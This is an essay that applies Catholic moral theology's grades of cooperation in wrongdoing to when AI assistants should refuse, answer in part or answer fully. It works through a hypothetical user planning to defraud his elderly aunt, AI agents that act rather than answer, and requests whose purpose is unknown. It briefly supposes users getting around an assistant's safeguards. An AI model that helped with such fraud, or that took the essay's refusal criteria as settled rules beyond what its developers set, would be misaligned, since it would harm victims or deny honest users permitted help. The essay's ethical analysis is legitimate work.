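# Proximate and remote cooperation as a test for when AI assistants should refuse harmful requests

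## What do formal, material, immediate, proximate and remote cooperation mean?

AI assistants are programs, such as ChatGPT and Claude, that answer questions and carry out tasks in ordinary language. Many of the requests they receive are dual-use, meaning that the answer has both legitimate and harmful uses. For example, someone who asks how to open an ordinary door lock without the key could be a tenant who has locked herself out, a hobbyist, a crime novelist or a burglar.

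An assistant can refuse such a request and provide none of what the person asked for. It can answer in part, perhaps explaining how the pins inside the lock hold it shut and suggesting a locksmith, while leaving out the tools and hand movements. Or it can answer in full.

Catholic moral theologians have worked for more than three centuries on a similar question about how far a person may knowingly help with something that someone else will use wrongly. They grade the help by the helper's intention, its closeness to the wrongful act and the reason for giving it. Their cases are about servants, shopkeepers, nurses and bank clerks. No published work seems to apply these grades to the refusals of AI assistants, so anyone who wants to do so has to start from the doctrine's own sources.

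Theologians call this kind of help cooperation, meaning contributing, by one's own act, to a wrong that another person has initiated. The American theologian Germain Grisez, in *Formal and Material Cooperation in Others' Wrongdoing*, distinguishes it from scandal, which in strict theological usage means leading another person into sin. A cooperator helps someone who has already decided to do wrong, but is not a full partner in the wrong. Farrell (2019), in *Does the Principle of Cooperation in Wrongdoing Work When Assessing Economic Complicity?*, illustrates this with getaway drivers. A driver who belongs to the gang that robs the bank is one of the robbers, while a taxi driver waiting for customers he dropped off there, or a man driving under threat of violence, is a cooperator.

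Avoiding all cooperation in this sense is close to impossible, so cooperation needs to be divided into grades. Grisez points out that grocers cooperate with gluttony and letter carriers with the use of pornography, and that many of them need their jobs to support a family.

### Intention: formal and material cooperation

The standard definitions come from Alphonsus Liguori (1696–1787), an Italian priest whom the Catholic Church later named patron of moral theologians. In 1679 Pope Innocent XI condemned the opinion that a servant commits no mortal sin if, out of fear of dismissal or rough treatment, he helps his master climb through a window to violate a young woman. Theologians then argued over whether the opinion was condemned because such help is always wrong or because the servant lacked a good enough reason. According to Curran (1974), in *Cooperation*, Liguori took the first view in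 the first edition of his *Theologia moralis* and the second in later editions. He came to think that the crime was so monstrous that only something like the fear of death could excuse the servant's help.

Liguori defines cooperation as formal when it "concurs in the bad will of the other", and formal cooperation is always sinful. Cooperation is material when it contributes only to the other person's bad action, which the cooperator does not intend. Material cooperation is permissible on three conditions. The helper's act must be good or indifferent in itself, so a noble purpose does not justify lying or stealing. The helper must have a just reason for acting. That reason must be proportionate to the gravity of the other person's wrong and to how close the help is to the wrongful act.

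The outward act alone does not settle which kind of cooperation it is. Grisez imagines two police officers whose assignment is to keep anti-abortion campaigners away from women approaching a clinic. George has money in the clinic and wants it to do good business. Jane opposes abortion and is afraid of losing her job. They stand on the same pavement doing the same thing, and on Grisez's analysis George cooperates formally and Jane materially. (His examples, like most in this literature, assume the Catholic judgment that abortion is wrong. A reader who rejects that judgment can put in some other wrong, and the grades work the same way.)

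A helper can also cooperate formally by sharing only part of a wrongdoer's intention. One of Grisez's cases is especially useful for thinking about AI assistants because the help is information. Angela, who runs a criminal syndicate, wants to burn down a rival's warehouse for revenge. Tony tells her when a delivery of highly flammable goods will arrive, because he enjoys watching big fires and doesn't care about revenge. Although Tony only provides information, he cooperates formally because he and Angela both intend the warehouse to burn.

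A formal cooperator also doesn't have to like the wrong. Grisez describes a manager who finds prostitution repugnant but arranges for an escort agency to supply a client, because the client's contract depends on it. Her cooperation is formal because she intends the wrong as a means to the contract. Thomistica's *Some Simple Mistakes about Formal Cooperation* (2012) also distinguishes intending a thing from wanting it, because if the two were identical, nobody could be coerced into formal cooperation.

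Theologians disagree about how broadly to read "concurs in the bad will." As Farrell notes, cooperation is commonly called formal when the helper intends the wrongdoer's act and material when the helper does not. Flannery (2021), in *Avoiding illicit connection with evil*, argues that Liguori meant something broader. Liguori ruled that a servant may never carry love letters to his master's concubine, even out of grave fear, because doing so is formal cooperation. Yet the servant need not share his master's purpose. On Flannery's reading, a person cooperates formally by taking part in a situation whose whole meaning comes from the wrongdoer's plan. A medical student who hates abortion but hands over the instruments in order to pass his internship therefore cooperates formally.

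F. E. Klueg, in the encyclopedia entry *Sin, Cooperation in*, broadens the category of formal cooperation differently. Klueg counts help as formal if by its nature it serves only the wrong, whatever the helper says about his state of mind. The example is fetching a ladder for a burglar who asks for one to get into a house. Selling whiskey to a drunkard is different, because whiskey has other uses and the shopkeeper need not share his customer's plans. Flannery reports that Liguori, however, called holding a ladder for a thief an indifferent act, which would make it material cooperation.

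The disagreement matters less than it may seem to. The narrow definition, which requires sharing a bad intention as an end or as a means, is easier to apply, and it can account for Klueg's point if help that has no innocent use is treated as strong evidence of a shared intention. Instructions for opening a lock are more like whiskey than like the burglar's ladder, at least until the person asking reveals that the lock is someone else's.

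### Closeness: immediate, proximate and remote cooperation

Liguori had made closeness one of the two things to which a reason must be proportionate, but the seminary textbook writers who followed him were the ones who divided it into grades. They called cooperation immediate when the helper's behaviour is itself part of carrying out the wrongful act, and mediate when it is separate behaviour that contributes to the act. They then divided mediate cooperation into proximate, which contributes more directly, and remote, which contributes less directly.

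The usual example of immediate cooperation is the bank employee who opens the vault and bags the cash for armed robbers. Grisez also counts a secretary who types letters containing her employer's lies as an immediate cooperator, presumably because the typed letter is the lie. He assigns no grade to the grocer or the letter carrier. The grocer looks remote by the textbook definitions, since the customer still has to take the food home and overeat. The letter carrier's grade is more arguable, because he delivers the very thing that the customer misuses.

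The clearest example that takes one person through every grade comes from Health Care Ethics USA's *The Principles Governing Cooperation and Catholic Health Care* (2013), a text that the US bishops' doctrine committee reviewed and found appropriate in 2003. It describes a nurse in a hospital that performs some abortions. If she wants the abortion to happen and hands the doctor the instruments, she cooperates formally. If she hands them over but does not want the abortion, her cooperation is material and immediate. Preparing the patient beforehand, including sedating her, is mediate and proximate cooperation. Filling out the admission forms at the front office is mediate and remote.

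Other authors draw the boundaries differently. Klueg counts an anesthetist at a wrongful operation as a proximate cooperator and a nurse who prepares the instruments as a remote one. In *The Principle of Cooperation*, Keenan and Kopfensteiner (1995) follow an earlier Jesuit author, Gerald Kelly, who held that a nurse assisting at such an operation does the same work as at any other, so her act remains distinct from the surgeon's. They would call her cooperation immediate if she performed the operation herself. Farrell concedes that the literature has no exact criterion for telling proximate from remote cooperation.

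Part of the difficulty is that writers measure closeness differently. The Pontifical Academy for Life, the Vatican's bioethics academy, measures it by time or material connection in *Moral Reflections On Vaccines Prepared From Cells Derived From Aborted Human Foetuses* (2005). Farrell suggests counting the causes that come between the help and the harm, at least where the helper did not intend those later causes. Kissell (1995), in *Cooperation With Evil*, considers how closely the helper's act resembles the wrong itself and how effectively it achieves the wrongdoer's purpose. She notes that distance in time and space cannot be the only measure, because a hospital administrator can set a policy a month ahead from a thousand miles away and still be closely involved. She concludes that people grasp proximity more by intuition than by concept.

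Farrell's count of intervening causes is a better measure of how remote an AI assistant's answer is from a harm than physical distance or time, which are of little use here. Someone who learns how to open a lock still has to get the tools, practise, choose a house and decide to go in, and each step makes the answer more remote from the burglary.

The Pontifical Academy for Life defines the grades much as the textbooks do, with some additions. It describes mediate cooperation as fulfilling the conditions that make the wrong possible, for example by supplying instruments or products, which would cover most of what an assistant provides. The Academy also says that immediate cooperation is always proximate, whereas the textbooks reserve "proximate" for a grade of mediate cooperation. The textbook usage is less confusing. The Academy holds that immediate material cooperation in grave attacks on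 human life is always illicit. It also recognises passive cooperation, which is failing to denounce or prevent a wrong when one had a duty to do so. An assistant that declines to help a burglar does not cooperate actively, but whether anyone should also report him is a separate question.

### Proportionate reason and duress

In the textbooks, the strength of the reason needed to justify helping depends on how close the help is to the wrongdoing, and so, in part, does the verdict. Grisez denies that closeness matters in itself, apart from the harms that tend to go with it. The textbooks combine closeness with necessity, which is how much the wrongdoer depends on this particular helper. Kissell gives the example of a village's only nurse, whose help in any procedure is more necessary than that of a nurse in a large city. Curran summarises the resulting scale, which fits in a small table.

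| | The wrongdoer can manage without the help | The wrongdoer needs the help |
|---|---|---|
| **Remote** | slight reason | grave reason |
| **Proximate** | grave reason | notably grave reason |

An orderly may work merely for the salary in a hospital where abortions take place, because his help is remote and anyone could replace him. A doctor may act as first assistant at an illicit operation if he would otherwise risk losing his position, as long as he does not perform the operation itself. The textbooks are stricter about harm to third parties. Someone whose help is proximate and necessary may contribute to such harm only to escape a similar or slightly smaller evil. A pharmacist may therefore hand poison to a man who means to kill his wife if the man is pointing a gun at him. No private advantage justifies help that is proximately necessary to a grave public evil.

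The pharmacist case is hard to accept, and it shows how much the scale leaves to judgment, since "grave" and "notably grave" are not quantities. Grisez complains that Liguori's formula gives no way to tell whether a reason is proportionate, and he offers a long list of considerations: how many people the wrong would hurt, how lasting and how likely the damage would be, whether refusing would prevent it, and whether the helper could serve the same good purpose another way. He does not think anyone can add these up on a single scale. In his account, a prudent person compares the whole case for acting with the whole case against, and if that fails, asks how the act would look from the position of each person it affects.

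Duress complicates the rule about immediate cooperation. Robbers are threatening the bank employee, so few people would blame him for filling the bags. Grisez argues that the threat gives the employee a reason for acting that he ordinarily lacks, so he chooses to do as the robbers demand and avoid being shot, not to defraud the bank. Many textbook authors reached a similar result by allowing immediate material cooperation where only an instrumental good such as money was at stake, but not where a basic good such as life was.

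In the United States the argument moved to hospitals. In an appendix approved in 1994, the US bishops called immediate material cooperation wrong "except in some instances of duress", and added that without duress it is equivalent to implicit formal cooperation. By "implicit" they meant cases in which a helper denies sharing the wrongdoer's object but nothing else explains what the helper is doing. Keenan and Kopfensteiner defended this account with the example of a Catholic clinic for the poor that must provide contraceptives or lose its resident physicians. They say the clinic cooperates immediately but not formally, and that the closer an institution comes to the wrong, the more evident the duress has to be.

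Grisez found the appendix incoherent because it first defines formal and material cooperation as mutually exclusive, then treats some material cooperation as equivalent to formal cooperation. His objection seems logically right. The text in Health Care Ethics USA drops the exception and states that immediate material cooperation is wrong. The seventh edition of the bishops' directives, USCCB's *Ethical and Religious Directives for Catholic Health Care Services* (2025), replaces all earlier editions, so the appendix is no longer current.

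The exception probably doesn't matter for AI assistants, because nobody is threatening the assistant with violence and the pressure on its developer is mostly commercial. Grisez allows that this looser kind of pressure can sometimes be a sound reason for accepting a bad side effect, but it cannot excuse an act that is wrong in itself.

### The questions in order

Grisez advises ruling out formal cooperation first, then checking the act itself and its purpose, and only after that arguing about proportion. The order saves effort, because no reason, however strong, rescues an act that fails at an early stage. Health Care Ethics USA orders its questions by intention, then by participation in the wrongful act, then by closeness. Combined and put to a request, they make up what may be called the cooperation test:

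1. Would the one who answers share the wrongdoer's bad intention, as an end or as a means? If so, the cooperation is formal: refuse.
2. Is giving the answer good or indifferent in itself, whatever the asker does with it? If not (because it is a lie, say), refuse.
3. Would the answer be part of carrying out the wrong? If so, the cooperation is immediate: refuse.
4. If the answer is separate from the wrong, does it contribute directly (proximate) or at some distance (remote)?
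5. Is there a just reason to answer, strong enough for the gravity of the wrong, the closeness of the help and the wrongdoer's need of it? If so, answer. If not, refuse, or look for a lesser answer that passes.

The last clause allows partial answers. Keenan and Kopfensteiner say a cooperator should stay as remote from the wrong as possible, and Grisez tells the conscientious helper to look for another way to serve the same good purpose. An assistant that explains how a lock works and recommends a locksmith does both, since the tenant gets indoors and the burglar learns little he can use. A full answer and a partial one are different acts, so the assistant has to apply the questions to each separately.

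According to Health Care Ethics USA, otherwise permissible help may still have to be withheld if it would cause scandal, which means leading others to do wrong. Clearly explaining what one is doing and why can reduce that danger.

Philosophers dispute whether an AI can intend anything or cooperate with anyone, but the people who set an assistant's policy can use the test as a rule for its answers either way. The doctrine has some precedent for this, since Health Care Ethics USA applies the same principles to hospitals and other institutions, whose responsibility it derives from that of the people in them. Policy writers also have to consider repetition, because a rule about how to answer questions about locks applies to everyone who asks. Grisez warns that regular cooperation is likely to have more and graver side effects than an isolated act.

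## How would the test sort requests when the wrongful purpose is known?

The cooperation test is easiest to apply when a user has told the assistant his purpose. Suppose Paul tells an assistant that he plans to trick his elderly aunt Ruth out of her savings. He asks it to write her a letter containing a false story and to suggest which of her fears the story should play on. He also asks how a power of attorney works. This is a document that authorises one person to manage another's money or other affairs.

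The assistant can know Paul's purpose without judging his character. Paul may sincerely believe that the money is his because Ruth once promised it to him. Curran argued that nobody can cooperate formally with a person who has no bad will, which would make Paul's sincerity important. Grisez rejects that argument in *Formal and Material Cooperation in Others' Wrongdoing*, holding that helpers answer for their own intentions, whatever the state of the other person's conscience. He grants that only God knows whether a wrongdoer has sinned, but he thinks people's intentions are often obvious from what they do and credibly say. Paul has described a plan to deceive someone, and the assistant can assess that plan.

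### One fraud, three requests

The letter fails the test. Ruth falls for the fraud by reading it, so writing it is part of carrying out the fraud, and the cooperation is at least immediate. It may be worse than that. Grisez says that an employee who drafts deceptive letters for her boss must herself intend to lie, and it is hard to see how anyone could write a convincing false story without aiming to convince. The letter therefore fails on intention and on the goodness of the act itself, regardless of how close the cooperation is.

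No reason could justify writing the deceptive letter. Duress is the usual candidate, but it wouldn't justify the letter even if Paul could threaten somebody. It can justify opening a vault for armed robbers because that act is not wrong in itself, whereas Catholic teaching holds that lying is. Grisez puts perjury and cheating customers among the acts that remain wrong under pressure, though the pressure may reduce the guilt. The assistant can offer to write a different letter, in which Paul tells Ruth the truth about his debts and asks for a loan, because that letter leaves the decision to her.

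Advice on Ruth's fears is one step further back, since Paul would still have to turn it into a story and tell it to her. The advice is proximate cooperation because it is separate from the deception but contributes to it directly. The test probably wouldn't reach the weighing of reasons, though, because the advice may fail the question about intention. According to *Living a Christian Life*, an earlier book by Grisez, cooperation is also formal when the helper's own plan includes the wrongdoer's success. The example is a building inspector who takes bribes to approve faulty construction and wants the builder's fraud to succeed because otherwise his bribes will come to light. Advice about Ruth's fears is similar, since it is good advice only if she pays.

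Even if the advice were merely material cooperation, perhaps because the assistant gains nothing from the fraud, the assistant would need a very strong reason to give it. The harm would fall on Ruth, who has no part in the conversation, and Paul's wish for her money does not compare with the threat to the pharmacist who hands over poison at gunpoint. If Ruth's daughter asked which fears swindlers exploit so that she could warn her mother, she would have an excellent reason, but she would be asking for help with a different act.

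Explaining a power of attorney to Paul is remote cooperation. Before Ruth loses anything, he has to obtain the form, persuade her to sign it, satisfy whatever formalities the law requires, present it to her bank and then take the money for himself. He could also find the explanation in a library, so the answer gives him little uplift, meaning it adds little to what he could do without it. On the textbook scale, such help needs only a slight reason to justify it.

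The assistant may not have even that. People usually have very good reasons to learn about powers of attorney, especially when a relative is becoming frail. But those are reasons to explain the document to people in general, and Paul has just said he wants it for something else. *Living a Christian Life* describes a harsher case of the same kind, in which a gun store owner learns that a regular customer uses the guns and ammunition he buys there to carry out contract killings. If the owner keeps selling to him simply for profit, he cooperates only materially in the deaths, yet Grisez thinks the owner could hardly justify it.

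Fraud is less grave than murder, and explaining a legal form helps a swindler less than ammunition helps a killer. Refusing also probably wouldn't stop Paul, which weakens the case for refusing. But Grisez warns that help from "good" people reassures wrongdoers and makes them more obstinate. If an assistant read Paul's announcement and went straight on to the formalities, it would be treating the fraud as an ordinary errand. Grisez settles such cases by the Golden Rule, so the people who set the assistant's policy should ask whether they would accept the answer if Ruth were their mother.

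They probably wouldn't accept a neutral walk-through for Paul's use, and the assistant should decline to give one. A more limited answer passes the test more easily. The assistant can tell him that someone who holds a power of attorney generally has to use it for the benefit of the person who granted it, that taking the money would be a crime, and that Ruth should have her own lawyer. If she does need someone to pay her bills, that would be a just reason for a fuller explanation, although Paul is the wrong person to hold the power.

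### When the text is the wrong

Most of the older cases of cooperation involve objects or bodily help, such as a ladder, a gun or the instruments for an operation. An assistant mostly produces text, and in fraud, defamation and threats, the text is part of the wrong, not just a tool for committing it. For example, a letter that tells Ruth a false story is itself the deception.

In cases of theft or violence, an answer only helps someone prepare to do wrong. The distinction between proximate and remote cooperation matters more in these cases because some answers contribute much more directly than others. A general explanation of how locks work is remote from any burglary. Advice on getting through a particular neighbour's back door tonight is much closer, and a person who gave it knowing the purpose would find it hard to deny that he meant the burglar to get in.

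Grisez counts a secretary who types her employer's lies as an immediate cooperator, although somebody still has to post the letters. This suggests that drafting a false letter for Paul is immediate cooperation too. One could object that the draft is only a tool, since it deceives nobody until Paul sends it. The objection has some force, because he might have second thoughts. But sending the letter adds nothing to its content. The finished draft already contains every part of the deception that takes skill, and Paul only has to decide to send it to Ruth.

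Computer programs are harder to classify. A program that destroys someone's files is also text, and it does nothing until someone runs it, but then it does the damage without requiring further skill from anyone. Writing such a program for a person who has announced a target is therefore at least proximate cooperation, and is much more like writing Ruth's letter than explaining how locks work. Explaining in general how destructive programs spread is more like explaining locks.

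Treating text this way has the awkward consequence that even a small lie fails the test. If a user wants an email telling his manager that he is ill when he is going to the beach, the email fails just as the letter to Ruth does. Grisez accepts this strictness and advises conscientious people to rule out even a "harmless" lie before weighing side effects.

Many readers will find that excessive, and a developer doesn't have to adopt it. The Catholic prohibition on all lying is a separate doctrine from the grades of cooperation, which only classify ways of helping with something already considered wrong. A developer who thinks small social lies are harmless can leave them off the list of wrongs and still apply the grades to fraud, defamation and threats.

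### From typing lies to improving them

Grisez's example of a secretary named Helen shows how someone can move through the grades of cooperation without ever deciding to join a fraud. Helen takes a job at an export-import company, taking dictation and typing letters, and soon learns that some of the letters contain lies. She still types them carefully and corrects the grammar. Grisez thinks this work, considered in itself, may be acceptable material cooperation.

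Helen wants to keep the job and get ahead, so she begins suggesting occasional changes to make letters more effective. When a change makes a lie more credible, her cooperation becomes formal. Her employer notices her talent and may assign her to draft deceptive letters, which would require her to intend the lies herself.

Grisez's leniency about the typing doesn't fit the test as it stands. The typing is immediate cooperation, so under the test Helen should refuse, but Grisez gives closeness no weight in itself. The stricter rule seems better for AI assistants, at least when the lie would do serious harm. Helen may need her wages, though Grisez says a computer programmer in a fraudulent firm has less reason to stay if he can easily find a satisfactory job elsewhere. An assistant can decline to tidy up Paul's letter even more easily, since it has no family to support and plenty of other users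 to help.

Helen's corrections to the grammar also deserve more suspicion than Grisez gives them. People recognise fraudulent letters partly by their clumsy language, so correcting the grammar can make a lie more credible. For Helen this is a side effect, since she corrects every letter as part of her job as a secretary. If Paul asks the assistant to fix his spelling so that Ruth will think the letter is professional, the correction directly serves the lie. If he has already explained what the letter is for and just asks for a spelling check, the effect on Ruth is the same, and the assistant still has no adequate reason to help.

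According to *Living a Christian Life*, material cooperation leads to formal cooperation so often that this danger can be enough to rule it out. People who work with a wrongdoer come to share his purposes and hope he succeeds. An assistant has no salary to protect, but a long conversation can go the way Helen's case did. Paul might begin by asking for a spelling check, then for a smoother second paragraph, and then for a reply to the doubts Ruth has raised. An assistant that compares each request only with the last will miss the change, because each is only a little worse than the one before. It can avoid this by comparing each request with the purpose Paul stated at the start.

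Helen's moral position can also change while her work stays the same. Grisez imagines that she has had some pay raises and finds it hard to leave when she discovers that the company belongs to a criminal syndicate and that the lies are essential to its grossly immoral business. Now that she knows how serious the wrong is, she may no longer have a proportionate reason even to type.

The same thing can happen in a conversation that starts innocently. Paul might get help with Ruth's household budget for an hour before he mentions the fraud. Once he does, any further answer about the budget needs a fresh assessment. The earlier answers were not wrongful, because nothing in the conversation had revealed the plan.

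### Corrections, repairs and harmless parts

Paul might paste in his own plan and ask the assistant what is wrong with it. The assistant would then contribute only criticism, which sounds more innocent than writing the plan.

Grisez discusses hospital administrators who would prefer that no sterilisations take place in their hospitals, but who make sure that staff perform them competently. He argues that they cannot commit to having a procedure done properly without intending its result. The same reasoning applies to correcting Paul's plan. An assistant that finds and fixes the weak point is trying to make the fraud succeed, so its cooperation is formal and it should refuse.

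The assistant can still object to the plan by telling Paul that he would be committing a crime and could leave Ruth unable to pay for her care. But it should be careful with practical objections. If it warns Paul that the plan will fail at a particular point, he learns which point to strengthen, so the warning amounts to a correction even if the assistant phrases it as discouragement.

A request to fix one failed step can be serious even if it calls for less help than a review of the whole plan. Suppose that Ruth's bank has stopped a payment and Paul asks how to get it through. The answer might be a single sentence, but the failure is evidence that Paul can't manage without help, at least for now. The assistant would therefore need a stronger reason to help, and refusing might well stop the fraud. Giving Paul that sentence could be much worse than giving him several pages of background on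 how banks work.

The hardest requests are for parts of the fraud that are harmless in themselves. Paul might ask for a translation of a polite greeting, the total of twelve monthly payments or a neat layout for the letter. The assistant can supply any of these without wanting the fraud to succeed, so its cooperation is material, and whether it should help depends on its reason for helping.

Two cases in *Living a Christian Life* help to sort such requests. The gun store owner has only his profit to weigh against the killings. An engineer who keeps the utilities running in a hospital where some abortions take place has a better reason, because the same heating and electricity serve everything else the hospital does, and he earns his living from the job. An assistant that formats Paul's letter is like the gun store owner. The formatting serves only the fraud, so the assistant should decline,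 although it would do the same work for almost anyone else. OpenAI's rules for its models also treat a stated illicit purpose as a reason to withhold help that would otherwise be acceptable.

The assistant may still help Paul with some other requests. A soup recipe doesn't contribute to the fraud, and help with a plan for repaying his debts might remove his motive. Charging him for the service doesn't make the help formal cooperation. Grisez says that a person who supplies a tool for a theft in exchange for a share of the proceeds cooperates formally, since he has to intend that the theft succeed. A company that collects the same monthly fee whether or not Ruth pays has no such stake in the fraud's success.

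### From answering to acting

Many assistants now carry out tasks as well as answer questions. In *Reclaiming Human Agency in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Scherz and Green (2025) describe AI agents that use their own strategies to pursue a broad goal set by a user, who also gives them control of software and internet-connected apps. They write that such a program "would seem to act in the world itself."

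If Paul's assistant can send the letter as well as write it, the letter can reach Ruth without any further decision by Paul. Cooperation may then be the wrong description of what the assistant does. Grisez says that a doctor who performs a sterilisation is a principal agent of the act, not merely a cooperator, even if he is only doing what the patient wants. An assistant that sends the letter is in the same position as the doctor.

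| Part of Paul's plan | The assistant only answers | The assistant acts |
|---|---|---|
| The false letter | Writes it: immediate | Sends it: carries out the deception |
| The power of attorney | Explains it: remote | Prepares the form for Ruth to sign: proximate |
| Ruth's bank account | Explains what a bank transfer is: remote | Moves the money: carries out the theft |
| A program that sends the letter to other elderly people | Writes it: at least proximate | Runs it: carries out the deception |
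| A visit to Ruth | Looks up the train times: remote | Buys the ticket: still remote |

The grades move because an answer leaves Paul with work to do, and each piece of that work is a point at which he could fail or change his mind. An agent takes over some of the work and removes those points. A train ticket hardly matters in this respect, since Paul still has to make the journey and deceive Ruth when he arrives. (The assistant should decline to buy it anyway if he has said that the visit is for the fraud, for the same reason that it should decline the layout.)

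Agents can also choose the method. Helen's employer dictates the letters, but if Paul only tells an agent to get Ruth's savings, the agent has to choose the false story, the timing and the recipient of the money. It would then be devising the wrongful plan as well as carrying it out, which the textbooks' account of material cooperation doesn't cover.

An agent may discover the purpose halfway through a task, perhaps because Paul mentions it after the agent has scheduled several messages. The agent should cancel them, which only stops its own action. Warning Ruth or her bank would go further and raise questions about privacy and mistaken suspicion that the grades of cooperation can't resolve.

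The test is also harder to apply when one agent divides a job among several others. The agent that looks up Ruth's address may not be told about the fraud, so its task will look harmless. Developers can address this by passing the user's stated purpose along with each task. Otherwise, the system could carry out in parts a plan that it would refuse as a whole.

### Catholic writing on AI and responsibility

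Describing the agent as the one who carries out the deception fits poorly with official Catholic teaching on AI. *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a note from the Vatican's offices for doctrine and for culture, states that AI is a tool and not a person. It holds that only the human being is a moral agent, and that "full moral causality belongs only to personal agents, not artificial ones." Responsibility for using AI ethically starts with the people who develop, produce, manage and oversee it. Users share that responsibility and remain responsible for the power they delegate. On this account, Paul is as responsible for the letter his agent sends as he would be if he had posted it himself.

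It also follows that an AI assistant, strictly speaking, cannot cooperate in Paul's fraud any more than a ladder can cooperate in a burglary. Only the people who build and run the assistant could be cooperators, so the test applies to their decision about how it should answer people like Paul.

*Living a Christian Life* describes a hospital administrator who decides that his obstetrics department will offer sterilisation and ensures that each patient gives informed consent. Grisez considers this formal cooperation, even if the administrator finds sterilisation repugnant and tries to talk patients out of it, because he has made their purpose part of his own plan. A company that set up its assistant to write persuasive false letters for anyone who asked would be in much the same position. If the company instead had its assistant refuse such letters, but a determined user sometimes got around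 the safeguards, it would be cooperating materially at most. The remaining question would be whether its precautions were adequate given the harm.

Other Catholic writers on AI have mostly discussed responsibility by asking whether technology is neutral. The Vatican note denies that it is, while allowing that people can direct AI to good or bad ends. *The Pope Says It's Impossible to Call AI 'Morally Neutral'* (Welch, 2026) reports that Pope Leo XIV has taken the same view and urged developers to act responsibly. A commentary in The Catholic Herald (2026) starts from how fallen human beings are likely to misuse AI. It classes AI as a "serious", or dangerous, tool if it can do great harm in inexperienced or impaired hands, and it accepts strict regulation of such tools, as with cars and firearms. This resembles the gun store case, but the comparison supports rules about who may have a dangerous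 tool and under what safeguards. It gives less guidance on what a seller should do about a customer whose plans he knows.

Catholic Moral Theology's *Are Chatbots Like War?* is more systematic, adapting the criteria for a just war to generative AI and starting from a presumption against using it. A Christian may use it only as a last resort, for a just cause, with the right intention and without producing graver evils. The essay rules out some uses in every case, including deception, and the Vatican note also calls using AI to deceive people immoral. Both would therefore condemn Paul's letter without relying on the grades of cooperation.

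The just-war criteria apply to Paul, though, not to whoever decides how to answer him. They can rule out his using a chatbot to deceive Ruth, but they don't settle whether the chatbot should explain a power of attorney to him once he has ignored them. No Catholic text on AI seems to address that question by classifying an assistant's help as formal or material, or as proximate or remote. Scherz and Green's edited volume, which came out of a research group convened by the Vatican's Centre for Digital Culture, has a chapter on whether an AI can have true agency but none devoted to cooperation in wrongdoing.

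## What does the test require when the user's purpose is unknown?

If Paul had kept his plan to himself, the assistant would have seen only a question about how a power of attorney works. Most people who ask that probably have a frail parent or are planning a long trip, and nothing in the message would have distinguished Paul from them.

Catholic writers on cooperation usually assume that the helper knows what the wrong is and who is doing it. In *Christian Moral Principles*, Grisez says that the problem typically arises when relatives, friends, employers or officials expect someone to help with a thing he would think it immoral to do himself. Such a helper doubts only whether he may help, while an assistant that doesn't know the user's purpose doesn't know whether there is any wrong. The closest cases in the tradition are about shopkeepers, who often serve strangers.

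### Sellers whose goods have good and bad uses

Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century theologian on whom the textbook writers built, sorted goods by their uses in a discussion of women's clothes and cosmetics in his *Summa Theologiae* (available in English as New Advent's *Modesty in the outward apparel*). He says a craftsman sins by making something people cannot use without sin, such as an idol, but not by making something they can use well or badly, such as swords and arrows. Making products that people mostly misuse is not wrong in itself, but he follows Plato in saying that the governing authority should remove such crafts from the state. On this view, a swordsmith can make a sword without knowing who will carry it, but the ruler has to consider what people in general do with swords.

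Davis (1943) gives more detailed rules for shopkeepers in *Moral and Pastoral Theology*, a Jesuit's textbook for priests. Selling something that has only a sinful use is usually wrong, though he thinks very few things are like that. If something has innocent uses but people don't ordinarily buy it for them, and the buyer's intention is not plainly bad, the seller should satisfy himself that the use will be innocent, provided he can do so without grave inconvenience. If something serves equally well for good or ill, Davis restricts the sale only when the buyer's bad purpose is obvious. The seller then needs a weightier reason for selling than avoiding lost profit.

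EWTN's *Morality of Cooperation in Evil* classes the sale of a weapon to someone who then commits murder as mediate cooperation, because the weapon does not make the murder necessary. Davis objects to giving someone drink without sufficient cause when the giver knows that person will get drunk. The taxi driver in *Cooperation, also with evildoers* likewise takes a passenger to a bar knowing that the passenger is an alcoholic. A driver who did not know this would not need to justify the trip.

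Questions about locks and powers of attorney belong with Davis's ordinary goods, so an assistant can answer them without asking why the user wants to know. But most people who ask how to track another adult's phone without her noticing probably want to spy on somebody, though some might have a good reason, for example a charity worker who helps women find hidden trackers. Under Davis's rule, the assistant would find out more before helping.

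Davis also says that a seller need not inquire or refuse if doing so would mean a serious loss of business. A developer could use that to excuse almost anything, since users dislike questions and can go to a competitor. Grisez is stricter in *Christian Moral Principles*, where he tells Christians to avoid cooperation when the wrong harms someone else and their own good is the only reason to help. His rule is the better one for developers to follow, at least where the harm is serious. It still lets them consider what honest users would lose from a refusal, which is usually a much stronger reason to answer than revenue.

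### Weighing a wrong that may not happen

Davis thinks no question in moral theology is harder than cooperation, and he expects theologians to disagree about all but the most obvious cases. The list of considerations in *Formal and Material Cooperation in Others' Wrongdoing* is the most useful guide when harm is uncertain.

Grisez wants the helper to ask whether the bad effect is certain, more likely than not, or only a risk, and if it is a risk, how great. The helper should also ask how many people the effect would hurt and how badly, which are separate questions because a minor injustice may affect thousands. Grisez measures the loss of property by its effect on the person's life, so losing fifty dollars can be worse for a poor man than losing five thousand is for a billionaire. He measures bodily harm by its extent, how long it lasts and how much it disrupts the victim's life. Losing a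 leg is worse than breaking one because the break will heal.

The reason to refuse is stronger if refusing would probably prevent the wrong or make it much less damaging, or if the helper has another acceptable way to achieve his good purpose. It is weaker if he has a duty that he can't otherwise fulfil. Grisez's example is a man of sixty who can support his family only by staying in a job that involves him in his employer's subtle frauds.

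Finally, Grisez has the helper consider how sure he is of each of these judgments, including the reasons for helping as well as those against. An assistant that receives a question about powers of attorney with no context can't be sure whether the user is a swindler or someone with a frail mother, so it has to rely on what it knows about the people who generally ask.

The table applies the list to two requests from users who give no reason for asking. The entries are rough estimates.

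| What Grisez considers | How does a power of attorney work? | How can I track another adult's phone without her noticing? |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of misuse | Low | High |
| Who would suffer, and how badly | One person, who may lose the savings she needs for her care | One person, whom the user may stalk or attack |
| How lasting the harm would be | Often permanent, since an old person can't earn the money again | Fear for years, or injury or death |
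| Whether refusing would prevent it | Hardly ever, because banks and libraries explain the form | Sometimes, because many people couldn't work out the steps |
| Another way to serve a good purpose | Not needed, though a warning about abuse would help | Explain how to find and remove a tracker |
| Confidence in these judgments | Fairly high | High about the harm, low about any innocent purpose |

Explaining the form passes the test easily. Providing the tracking instructions fails unless the user gives a good reason, and even then she may only need an explanation of how to find a tracker.

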